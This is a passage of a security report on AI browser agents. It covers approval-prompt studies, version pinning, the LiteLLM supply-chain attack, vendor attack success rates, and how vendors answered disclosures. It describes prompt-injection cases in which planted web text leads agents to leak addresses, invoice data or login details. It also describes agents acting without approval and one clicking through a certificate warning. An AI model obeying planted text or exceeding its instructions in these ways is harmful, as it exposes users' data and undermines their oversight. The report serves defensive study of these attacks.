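Suppose the traveller's agent has found a Friday train for £54 and asks for approval before paying. Earlier in the task, planted text led it to submit the traveller's home address through a search box on another site, so that site already has the address. The checkout page doesn't show this, and refusing to pay wouldn't get the address back.

| Harm | Would a payment confirmation stop it? |
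|---|---|
| Wrong day or station | Yes, if the request shows the journey and the traveller reads it |
| Unwanted insurance, or a price over £60 | Yes, if it shows each charge |
| Payment to a fake ticket seller | Only if the traveller recognises that the seller is wrong |
| A cheaper fare that planted text steered the agent away from | No, because the traveller sees only the chosen fare |
| A home address typed into an earlier search box | No |
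| A subscription revealed by an earlier click | No |
| An email sent from the traveller's account | No, unless sending email has its own confirmation |

In assisted browsing, the traveller would have had to type the address into the search box. They might have done so, since people often fill in unnecessary form fields, but they would have had a chance to stop.

Developers could add a confirmation before the agent types private data, as SOPGuard does when text crosses between sites. But a single step can look harmless even when the person sees exactly what will happen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text makes the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor.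 The recipient and the file name both look right, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains data the user wanted to withhold.

The researchers tested whether more context would help by asking 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
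|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing context more than halved the mistakes, but reviews took about twice as long. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though reviewing requests was their only job. The requests concerned email, documents and purchasing rather than web browsing.

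### How people answer approval requests

The largest published figures come from coding. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August the company's figure was 97%. Most requests are for routine, safe commands, so neither figure proves that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as would be expected if testers were approving out of habit. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving the command. Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing permission requests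 with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the outcome.

Everyday tasks give people a better chance of recognising a bad request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day that included email and an airport trip. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

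One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action, and on average they blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested ones. Twelve people let the assistant add $12 of travel insurance, twelve let it read recent bank transactions, and twelve let it read private messages. Thirty allowed a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the group approved about a third of the unrequested actions. The study had no attacker, and nobody had disguised the requests.

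People also struggle to judge which data a task needs. In Wu, Yang and colleagues' *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), 203 people decided what data an imaginary assistant could share with tools for travel, banking and other purposes. The researchers had included some items that the tasks didn't need. Participants shared these items 78.2% of the time when they believed them necessary, and more than a third of the time even when they correctly judged them unnecessary.

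Participants were more careful with sensitive data, sometimes too careful, and withheld passport details in 54% of requests. That caution might protect a traveller from a ticket site that unnecessarily requires a passport number for a domestic journey, but it would also block some bookings that need one. The study used invented situations, and the researchers had first asked participants about privacy and warned them that the assistant might collect too much. People who are just trying to catch a train may share more.

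Similar problems long predate AI agents. Felt and colleagues (2012), as summarised by Hossain and colleagues, found that few people paid attention to or understood the permission screens shown when they installed an app. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people tend to accept consent boxes that look like familiar small print. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that the effect of browser warnings depends strongly on their design, which suggests that people don't ignore every warning.

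### When a confirmation is worth having

The best argument for asking the user to approve an agent's actions is that only the user knows what they want. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) adds that a second model checking the agent can be fooled by the same kind of planted text. The paper found approval requests in 15 of 21 agent products, including several for coding.

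Confirmations also seem to work better when they are rare and concern something the person cares about. Tang's participants almost always examined the agent's work when it asked before placing an order. Payments, deletions and messages to other people are good candidates for confirmation because they are hard to undo. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) likewise recommends focusing human attention on consequential steps that are hard to reverse. Sending private data to a new site should also require confirmation, though it may look like ordinary typing.

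Cutting the number of approval requests isn't enough by itself. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They saw 10.9 approval requests on average instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action. The comparison is imperfect because people saw a request only if they had chosen "ask", and Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group. Still, it doesn't support the idea that people scrutinise requests more carefully just because there are fewer of them.

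Too many vague approval requests can make people turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request hadn't made clear what the command would do.

The wording of an approval request matters most when planted text has already misled the agent. The agent may describe typing a home address as a necessary part of finding a train, and the traveller has little reason to doubt it. Anthropic designed its automatic check with this danger in mind. The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. A person who sees only the explanation has to rely on exactly what is withheld from the model. A safer request would take the recipient,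 the amount and the data directly from the software's record of the action.

Li and colleagues found that security warnings often increased people's trust in an agent, apparently because the warnings made it seem open about its risks. The researchers recommend warnings that interrupt the work and take little effort to check.

Some products don't ask for approval when a user might expect them to. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five agents in May and June 2026. They found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. Agent mode opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT required approval for the same access in an ordinary chat. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting but still created an email draft without asking. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how a browser agent may accept a website's own consent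 screen on the user's behalf, so the screen doesn't guarantee that a person approved.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its automatic check would replace approval of each action as the default in most Claude apps on several paid plans. In the experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands testers were asked to approve. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases where the agent had exceeded its instructions, and Anthropic warned at the time that this version was no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high. These results come from coding, so they don't show whether such a check would detect a home address being entered into a train site's search box.

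## Should an agent's software be held at a fixed version?

A check or a model that did well in a company's tests may behave differently after the next update. Developers can prevent this with version pinning, which holds software, a dependency or a model at one named version until they choose to change it. Pinning keeps out bad new releases and lets testers repeat a test on the same software. It also keeps the pinned version's flaws, including those that its developers have repaired in later versions and described publicly.

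An agent has three parts that can be held at a fixed version separately. The browser engine loads pages and runs their scripts. The agent framework, such as Browser Use, turns the model's output into clicks and typing, and it relies on third-party packages. The last part is the model and its standing instructions.

| Pinned part | What the pin keeps out | What the pin keeps in |
|---|---|---|
| Browser engine | Changes that break the agent's controls | Bugs that let a hostile page run its own code |
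| Framework and packages | A release that an attacker has tampered with | Flaws such as Browser Use's faulty list of allowed sites |
| Model and instructions | Unannounced changes in behaviour | Weakness to any planted wording that already works |

The case for pinning software to a fixed version is weakest for the browser engine, because Google publishes so many fixes that attackers can study, and strongest for packages, as an attack in March 2026 showed.

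### Chrome's repairs in 2026

Many agentic browsers are built on Chromium, as Chrome is. When Chromium's developers fix a security bug, the fix appears in the public code before it reaches users. Security engineers call this delay the patch gap. During it, an attacker can study the fix to find the bug, then attack people whose browsers still have it.

Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) explains that changes to the main code typically take weeks to reach the version most people use. Google copies security fixes into that version sooner, depending on their severity, and releases them weekly. In July 2026 it was trying out two security releases a week.

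Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined, which took nearly two years at one version every four weeks. Language models now search Chrome's code for bugs and draft fixes for most of them. One bug found this way had been in the code for more than 13 years and could have let a hijacked page process read local files.

Many of these bugs must have been in older builds, so the surge doesn't mean that Chrome suddenly got worse. But each published fix gives attackers a hint about where to look, so a build that nobody updates becomes more dangerous over time.

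Google has also sped up its major releases. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran (2026) announced on 8 September that Chrome 153 would begin a two-week cycle, replacing the four-week one in use since 2021. They say Microsoft, Mozilla and Brave are moving in the same direction. A company that builds its own browser on Chromium has to combine each new version with its own changes and test the result, so its users wait for Google's release and then for the company's.

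### How far behind are agentic browsers?

Trail of Bits found that many agentic browsers were weeks or months behind on security patches. It warned that an attacker could use planted text to influence the agent and an old bug in the browser engine to take over the whole browser. It didn't name the browsers that were behind or say how far behind each one was.

Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, checked the browser versions of eight agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Claude for Chrome, by sending each to a web page that displays the visiting browser's version. Only Browserbase's Director was seriously out of date. On 19 September 2025, it was running Chromium 124, which was 16 major versions behind. That version had 340 published vulnerabilities by the time the researchers wrote their paper, though the count includes flaws that a web page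 may not be able to exploit. Browserbase had moved Director to a current version by 13 November.

The finding of one outdated browser out of eight may be compatible with the finding of "many". Ukani and colleagues were looking for significantly outdated browsers, so they may not have counted a delay of a few weeks. They also checked each product only once, and a browser that is current on the day of a test can be out of date a month later.

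The website Chromium Drift continuously tracks the delay. It compares the major Chromium version in each browser with the one in Chrome, using vendors' update information where it can and inspecting the browser's program files where it can't. It marks browsers yellow if they're one version behind and red if they're two or more behind.

In a May 2026 Hacker News discussion of the tracker, one commenter put Samsung's phone browser at version 136, about 11 versions behind Chrome, and said Samsung stays on one version for months and then skips several. Comet's version was hard to check. The tracker's creator said the site took it from an unofficial download page because Perplexity blocked automated downloads. Another participant then found a way to query Perplexity's own update service. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a bank login should be able to find out more easily how old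 its engine is.

### Why a lower number can still be patched

A browser with an old version number can still have recent security fixes, because developers can copy a fix into an older version without adding the new features around it, a practice called backporting. At the time of the Hacker News discussion, Vivaldi, another browser based on Chromium, was on version 146 but already included security fixes from version 147, according to its release notes.

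Vivaldi was following Google's slower release channel. Google's *Extended Stable channel* describes how companies that manage their employees' Windows and Mac computers can stay on one major version for eight weeks. That version is the same as ordinary Chrome for the first two weeks. For the next six, Google adds weekly security fixes where technically possible. By the end, ordinary Chrome is three versions ahead. The tracker would mark a browser on this channel red even though it was still receiving weekly fixes.

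Google's Chrome security team recommends the slower Extended Stable channel for highly sensitive environments where someone must vet software changes. But Google's help page for the channel describes the ordinary two-week version as the most secure choice, because some complex fixes and larger security improvements may reach only that version. A company on Extended Stable gets more time for testing and slightly less protection, but it still receives fixes, unlike a company that turns updates off.

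Running a current version also does not guarantee the protection that people get from their everyday browser. Six of the eight agents in Ukani and colleagues' study showed no warning on a test page that Google lists as a phishing site. In another test, Browser Use showed a warning about an untrustworthy security certificate, but the model clicked through it to finish its task.

### A build six weeks behind

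Suppose the Leeds traveller's agent runs in a browser whose vendor last added Chrome's security fixes on 5 May 2026. By 16 June, the browser is six weeks behind. *Browser Security in the Age of Mythos* (Litty, 2026) lists how many security issues Google fixed in each Chrome update over that period.

| Chrome update | Security issues fixed | Days available by 16 June |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 79 | 35 |
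| 19 May | 16 | 28 |
| 27 May | 151 | 20 |
| 2 June | 429 | 14 |
| 8 June | 74 | 8 |
| 11 June | 27 | 5 |
| 16 June | 33 | 0 |
| **Total** | **809** | |

The traveller's browser lacks all 809 fixes. They had been available to Chrome users for 16 days on average, and 675 of them (83%) for at least two weeks. If the vendor had caught up once, on 2 June, only 134 would be missing.

An attacker couldn't use all 809 bugs. Litty explains that turning a bug into a reliable attack is much harder than making the browser crash, although language models are making it easier. Litty's employer, Menlo Security, sells protection against browser attacks, so it gains from alarm about them. But each of the seven updates fixed at least one issue rated critical, and an attacker needs only one bug that works. The site-isolation study showed that in some agentic browsers, an attacker may not need the second bug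 normally required to reach other sites.

A person browsing with an assistant in the same outdated browser is exposed to the same bugs, but at least chooses which pages to open.

These figures come from an unusually busy period, so a browser held at one version for six weeks in a quieter year would miss far fewer fixes. But the tools that found the bugs are still in use, and Google was already planning for faster releases when it published its July figures.

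### When the new release is the dangerous one

LiteLLM is a software package that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on PyPI, the public store where most Python programmers get packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to a server that didn't belong to LiteLLM.

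The first of the two versions appeared at 10:39 UTC, and PyPI blocked both after about 40 minutes. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), the company was the first to report the problem to PyPI. The project owner's account closed a public report on GitHub as "not planned", and hundreds of bots flooded the discussion. FutureSearch concluded from this that attackers had very likely taken over the accounts of LiteLLM's author.

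During those 40 minutes, anyone who installed LiteLLM without naming a version could receive the malicious code. So could anyone who installed an agent framework that depended on LiteLLM, even if they had never heard of it. The project's official container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, was safe because LiteLLM had pinned the packages inside it.

LiteLLM ran a security scanner called Trivy before each release without pinning the scanner's version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) traces the theft of LiteLLM's publishing passwords to this scanner. Dholakia and Jaff believe a compromised copy ran in an environment that contained the passwords. Pinning the version would probably have prevented the attack, but keeping the passwords where the scanner couldn't read them might have prevented it too.

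Browser Use, which depended on LiteLLM at the time, first pinned the package and then removed it from its core dependencies. It published new versions on 24 and 25 March, as the release history in Zunic's *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026) shows. CrewAI, another agent framework, also told its users how to do without LiteLLM, arguing in its guide that fewer packages give an attacker fewer ways in. Removing a package protects more than pinning it, because nobody then has to decide when to update the pinned version.

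In its instructions for version 1.0.8, released on 22 November, Browser Use now advises users to pin the software to an exact version so that a bad release of Browser Use or a dependency can't arrive unnoticed. It tells them to "upgrade on purpose, after reading the release notes." The project also pins all ten packages that it depends on directly, but those packages have their own dependencies, which may still change unless the developer records a version for each one. The most careful developers also record a hash, a fingerprint of each file's contents, because an attacker with a stolen password may be able to replace a file without changing its version number.

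### The safe version that didn't stay safe

In March, LiteLLM advised users to pin version 1.82.6 or earlier, or to wait for a later version that it had checked. This was good advice for avoiding the stolen-password attack, but it soon became harmful to keep following it.

LiteLLM then commissioned an audit of its proxy, a server that passes requests from many users to the models. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) lists several flaws fixed in version 1.83.0, one of them critical. Two others were serious but could only help an attacker who already had a valid key. A later notice from Dholakia and Jaffer describes an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks those keys. It affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, including the "safe" March version and the release that fixed the earlier flaws. A company that pinned the proxy in March and never updated it would have been exposed to these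 flaws, but a browser agent that used LiteLLM only as a package, without running the proxy, may not have been.

In a similar case, the security company Aikido warns that versions 0.7.8 to 0.11.0 of Browser Use could send real passwords and keys to the model, because the software failed to replace them with placeholders in the results of some actions. Those versions came out between 17 September and 10 December 2025. A developer who pinned one of them would still have the flaw today, while one who stayed on 0.7.7 would have avoided it but missed every other repair since then.

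After the attack, LiteLLM adopted a compromise between the two dangers by waiting a while before installing a new release, so that other people have time to find problems with it. The malicious versions lasted 40 minutes, so a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid them. However, waiting also delays urgent fixes. Developers can make exceptions for announced security fixes, but then somebody has to read the announcements. There could be many to read for Browser Use, which published nine finished versions between 10 and 22 November 2026.

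### A security score belongs to one build

A published attack success rate describes one combination of model, instructions, agent software and browser. In DTap-Bench, for example, the same model had different rates in different agent software. The browser can also affect results. Ukani and colleagues ran Browser Use in both Chrome and Chromium on three pages with cookie banners. It accepted the cookies on all three pages in Chromium, but in Chrome only on the page that required a response. The difference came from an extension that Browser Use loaded into Chromium by default. An overlooked extension could distort a test of attacks in the same way, although accepting cookies isn't itself a security breach.

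More than one model may affect an agent's score. Google says that Chrome's agent uses one model to plan actions and another to check them. When the second model rejects an action, it sends back a reason so that the first can change its plan. A new version of either model could make the agent safer or less safe, and a tester who recorded only the first model's name wouldn't know why the score had changed.

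A model's name may not identify a specific model. According to Zunic's instructions, two of Browser Use's older options, "bu-fast" and "bu-ultrafast", are the same OpenAI model with different amounts of reasoning. Choosing either one also makes the agent work from the accessibility tree by default. A developer who writes "bu-fast" into a program has therefore pinned only a label, and the program would look the same if Browser Use put another model behind it.

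Packages can also change what a pinned model receives. A LiteLLM incident report describes an update that moved developers' instructions to a different place in the requests LiteLLM sent to some Claude models. The update reportedly disrupted caching, which lets a provider reuse earlier work, and LiteLLM fixed the problem in July. Nobody reported a security problem, but developers rely on the model to prioritize their instructions over a page's text, so they would have good reason to repeat their injection tests after such a change.

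If a provider silently updates a model, the old security score applies only to the previous version, and the new version could be more or less secure. In DTap-Bench's browser tests, attacks worked more often on GPT-5.4 than on GPT-5.2 in the same agent software, perhaps because the newer model was better at completing tasks.

A quick retest can easily miss a change when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose attacks used to succeed in 0.5% of runs, and a silent update raises this to 2%. If a tester runs 100 attacks after the update, the chance that none succeeds is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Without the update, it would be 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Seeing no successes is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. With 1,000 runs, the tester would expect about 20 successes after the update and five without it, a difference that is much easier to detect.

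Pinning the model makes such comparisons possible, where the provider allows it. Runs can still differ, which is why Google runs its bug-finding models over the same code several times. The pin also lasts only until the provider withdraws the model, a problem Saban found with several older tests. A model that never changes gives attackers time to find wording that works on it, and the adaptive tests suggest they often can.

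People who use a finished product usually can't hold any part of it at a fixed version. Some of the agents that Ukani and colleagues tested had no public version number, so the researchers recorded the date instead. The date helps identify the version, but companies often release updates gradually, so two people using the same product on the same day may have different versions.

### Who installs the update?

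Chrome downloads updates in the background but applies them only when it restarts. Google estimates that it needs one to two days to assess a flaw and write, test and release a fix, and says that waiting for people to restart can add significantly to the risk. Google is working on ways to replace parts of the browser while it runs. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts by itself if an update is waiting and no windows are open. Companies can also set their employees' browsers to show reminders and eventually force a restart.

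What happens with an agent depends on where its browser runs.

| The agent's browser | Who supplies engine fixes | What can hold them up |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own Chrome | Google | The user doesn't restart it |
| A separate browser, such as Comet | The vendor, using Google's fixes | The vendor's own work, then the restart |
| A remote machine run by a service | The service | The service's schedule, which the user can't see |
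| A server or container set up by a developer | The developer | Nobody rebuilds it |

An agent extension in an up-to-date Chrome uses the same engine as the person's own browsing, so delegation doesn't delay updates. The last two arrangements are the riskiest if neglected. For example, Anthropic's container for its computer-use agent came with a particular version of Firefox when Ukani and colleagues tested it. A copy of such a container normally keeps its original browser until someone replaces it, and no user is there to notice an update button.

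Developers sometimes have a reason to keep the browser engine at a fixed version. Google's *Version selection* explains that ChromeDriver, a program that other software can use to control Chrome, has to match the browser's version. If Chrome updates by itself and ChromeDriver doesn't, the agent may stop working. Updating and testing the two together is safer than updating neither, which keeps the agent running on an engine with published flaws.

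People put off restarting their browsers because they have tabs open and work to finish, but the developer of an unattended agent can start a new browser for every task, with the latest fixes already installed. A sensible routine would be to install engine fixes within a day or two, after a short automatic test, and keep packages pinned until someone has checked the new versions. After a change of model, the developer would run a new round of security tests before the agent used real accounts again. Restarting the browser halfway through a booking could leave the traveller with a payment and no ticket, so the developer can let tasks already under way finish on the old version while sending new ones to the updated browser. A time limit would prevent a stuck task from keeping the old engine running for weeks.

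## How do vendors test, disclose and repair?

Most people who use an off-the-shelf browser agent can't choose its version or run a thousand attacks on it, so they rely on the vendor to test it, choose sensible default settings and respond to reported flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic publish attack success rates in system cards, the safety reports they release with new models.

### The September system cards

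Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI published one for GPT-6 Astra two days later. Each company reported on a test of its own and one by Gray Swan, the company behind the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a browser test with 110 environments. Professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, developed attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic then made ten attempts per environment against newer models in Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. A program checked whether each attack had reached its goal.

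| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments where an attack worked, no safeguards | Successful attempts in auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.28% | 2 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.09% | 7 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.64% | 10 of 110 | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.04% | 18 of 110 | 0.09% |

Auto mode uses detectors that scan each page, along with the automatic check on actions that Anthropic also uses for coding. The detectors always run in Cowork, so the figures without safeguards don't reflect any Cowork user's set-up.

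No attack succeeded in the 110 environments, but attacks could still work in about 3% of similar environments. A bigger limitation is that Anthropic reused attacks that had worked against Opus 4.7 without adapting them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. In the same system card, Anthropic warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security, and its coding and desktop tests use an attacker trained on the test scenarios. In November 2025, Anthropic had tested browsing with an adaptive attacker that got 100 attempts per environment.

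Most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 occurred when an earlier Claude model answered in its place, as happens when Anthropic's filters suspect that a request involves hacking or biology. The earlier model answered in about 16% of the browser attempts, and these produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. That works out to a success rate of about 12% for those attempts and under 1% for the ones Fable 5.1 handled alone. A user who selects the newest model may therefore get an older and weaker one on some pages. Anthropic rated all the successful attacks low in severity and has since upgraded the model to Fable 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

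OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the failure rate against indirect prompt injections by GPT-Red, the company's automated attacker, fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. But OpenAI also used GPT-Red's approach to train Astra, so an unfamiliar attacker might succeed more often. The improvement was proportionally smaller on Gray Swan's test, where the chance of at least one successful attack in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

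OpenAI also built a browsing task in which the agent could come across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions 52% of the time. Astra never did, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs.

Perplexity's BrowseSafe++ figures are for other companies' models, so they aren't attack rates for Comet. Google's December 2025 account of Chrome's agent described its design, including a restriction that limits the agent to sites related to the task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it's unclear how Chrome decides which sites are related, or whether a hostile page could influence that decision. An attack rate would have been less informative for the assistants that Microsoft and Brave offered in early 2026, because neither could click or type.

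### Why the rates can't be ranked

The success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 depended heavily on the test. Attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts in Anthropic's browser test, but in 30.66% of tasks in BrowseSafe++, where the attacker could revise the text and try up to 64 times. Anthropic reused attacks written for another model and counted each attempt separately.

Gray Swan's benchmark is the closest thing to a common test. The chance that at least one of 15 attack attempts succeeded was 1.0% for Fable 5.1 and 8.5% for Astra. In Anthropic's comparison, which came out before Astra, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, at 9.2%.

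Even these scores come from different conditions. OpenAI supplied a version of Astra with its safeguards on, whereas Gray Swan tested Fable 5.1 without Anthropic's protections against prompt injection. The attack collections also differed slightly, with 1,810 attacks for Astra and 1,804 for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 probably resisted these attacks better, since the gap is wide even though the difference in safeguards favoured OpenAI. But the scenarios cover coding, software tools and control of a computer's screen, with no separate category for browsing. Fable 5.1's rate for screen control, the closest of the three to browsing, was 4.1%.

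A benchmark's contents can also change while its name stays the same. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. In the Fable 5.1 system card, the same model's rate is 4.8%. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report in the meantime, so the higher rate isn't evidence that Opus 5 had become less secure.

A stronger attacker can change the order of models from a single company. In Anthropic's coding tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of the attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with the models' reasoning switched on:

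| Model | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The models rank differently in each column. Fable 5.1 looks the least secure against the first attacker and the most secure against the stronger one once the detectors are on. These results come from coding, and an older model answered most of the requests sent to Fable 5.1. Still, changing the attacker could reorder browser agents in the same way.

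Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attempts to override its instructions, but indirect attacks, the kind a browser agent encounters on web pages, succeeded about 21 times as often. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the previous generation. A company that reported only its rate for direct attacks would make its browser agent look safer than it is.

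Anthropic's documents give different attack success rates for the same model. For Opus 5 without extra safeguards, the rate is 3.8% in the announcement of the Chrome extension's general release and 2.09% in the system card. The first figure is a share of the attacks that reached the model, while the second is a share of all attempts, and the runs may also have used different settings.

Both companies also retire tests once their models pass almost everything. This keeps the tests informative but makes progress hard to track over several years. Anthropic dropped its first browser test after no attack succeeded against its newest models. On the harder replacement, which uses newer attacks, the best safeguards available in November 2025 reduced the success rate of attacks that reached Opus 4.5 only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

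The most reliable comparisons are between an old and a new model on one vendor's test, with the same attacks and settings. Users can judge from them whether an upgrade helped, but not which company's browser agent to choose.

### What agents may do by default

In early 2026, users of the extension then called Claude for Chrome could let it act without asking, but they saw a warning. Roesner and Kohlbrenner quote it as beginning "HIGH RISK: Claude can take most actions on the internet now."

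Claude in Chrome now acts by default without asking the user to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, a classifier compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. A detector also warns Claude of likely attacks on a page, and Claude may then check with the user. Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

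By default, OpenAI gives the model a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions on when to stop and ask the user, for instance before a purchase. OpenAI tested the policy in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. The percentages show how often the agent did something the user didn't want.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
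|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Disclosure of data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message to others | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy greatly reduced unauthorised transactions by Sol and reduced Astra's somewhat. It had no measurable effect on Astra's data disclosures, perhaps because the agent didn't identify disclosure as a step that required asking first.

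The two defaults could fail in different ways. OpenAI's policy depends on the agent's model following its instructions, which attackers try to prevent by planting text. Anthropic's classifier is a separate check, so an attacker has to get past both it and the agent. But if the classifier makes a mistake, the user may never get the chance to refuse the action.

Google's defaults for auto browse, such as leaving payments to the user, are closer to OpenAI's. In the Washington tests, Brave's assistant and Chrome with Gemini asked the user before reading other tabs, while Edge's Copilot didn't. Every product Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested except Claude for Chrome saved the user's conversations, so a summary of a private page could remain in the user's account long after they closed the tab.

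### BioShocking

In June 2026, the browser security company LayerX published an attack it called BioShocking, which worked on six products: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. In each case, a hostile page got the agent to copy login details from a harmless test file in a code repository that the tester was signed in to, and pass them to the attacker.

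LayerX reported the flaw to Perplexity on 20 October 2025, to OpenAI and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma on 30 October, and to Anthropic on 26 January 2026. By publication, according to LayerX, OpenAI had fixed the flaw and Anthropic had tried to, but its patch had failed. Perplexity had closed the report without acting on it, and the other three vendors hadn't responded.

These statuses come from LayerX, a company acquired by Akamai that sells protection for AI browsers. Mascellino (2026) wrote on 24 June in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that Infosecurity Magazine had contacted the vendors, but the article quotes no replies. SecurityWeek's *‘BioShocking’ Attack Tricks AI Browsers Into Stealing Credentials* repeats LayerX's account. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, also warned in *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*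 (2026) that both businesses and ordinary users could lose passwords.

The only confirmed repair was to Atlas, which OpenAI shut down soon afterwards, in August. LayerX's status table doesn't cover the desktop app and Chrome extension that replaced Atlas. Anthropic's classifier might stop this kind of theft, because copying login details wouldn't match what the user had asked for. But the announcement of the general release of Anthropic's extension doesn't mention BioShocking, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has replaced its failed patch.

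### How vendors answered the Washington team

Roesner and Kohlbrenner gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice before they published their findings on the same-origin policy. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call "thoughtful". OpenAI declined the report. Anthropic, Perplexity and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, hadn't replied when the paper came out.

The researchers' web page lists Firefox both among the vendors that declined the report and among those that hadn't replied, and it omits Perplexity. The paper is probably more reliable because it lists each vendor once. The researchers praise Microsoft's reply, but gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study.

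The table adds BragJack, the attack in which a malicious browser extension took over AI features.

| Vendor | Washington findings | BioShocking | BragJack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No reply | Patch failed | Paid $600 |
| Brave | Acknowledged | Not listed | Not listed |
| Google | Acknowledged | Not listed | Fixed in January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Acknowledged | Not listed | Fixed in July 2026 |
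| Mozilla | No reply | Not listed | Not listed |
| OpenAI | Declined | Fixed | Not listed |
| Perplexity | No reply | Closed without action | Paid $7,000 |

Perplexity paid the largest bounty listed for BragJack but took no action on BioShocking. BragJack exploited a software flaw, while BioShocking manipulated the model through a web page. Perplexity may regard only BragJack as a security flaw, though LayerX doesn't say why the company took no action on BioShocking. Perplexity also initially classified CometJacking, an earlier attack LayerX disclosed in October 2025, as having no security impact.

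Some companies invite reports of attacks on the model. Anthropic has listed a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, among its tests of resistance to prompt injection. Security researchers at Brave also examine rival products, and in August 2025 two of them, Chaikin and Sahib, published an indirect prompt injection attack against Comet.

### Does a weakness count without a complete attack?

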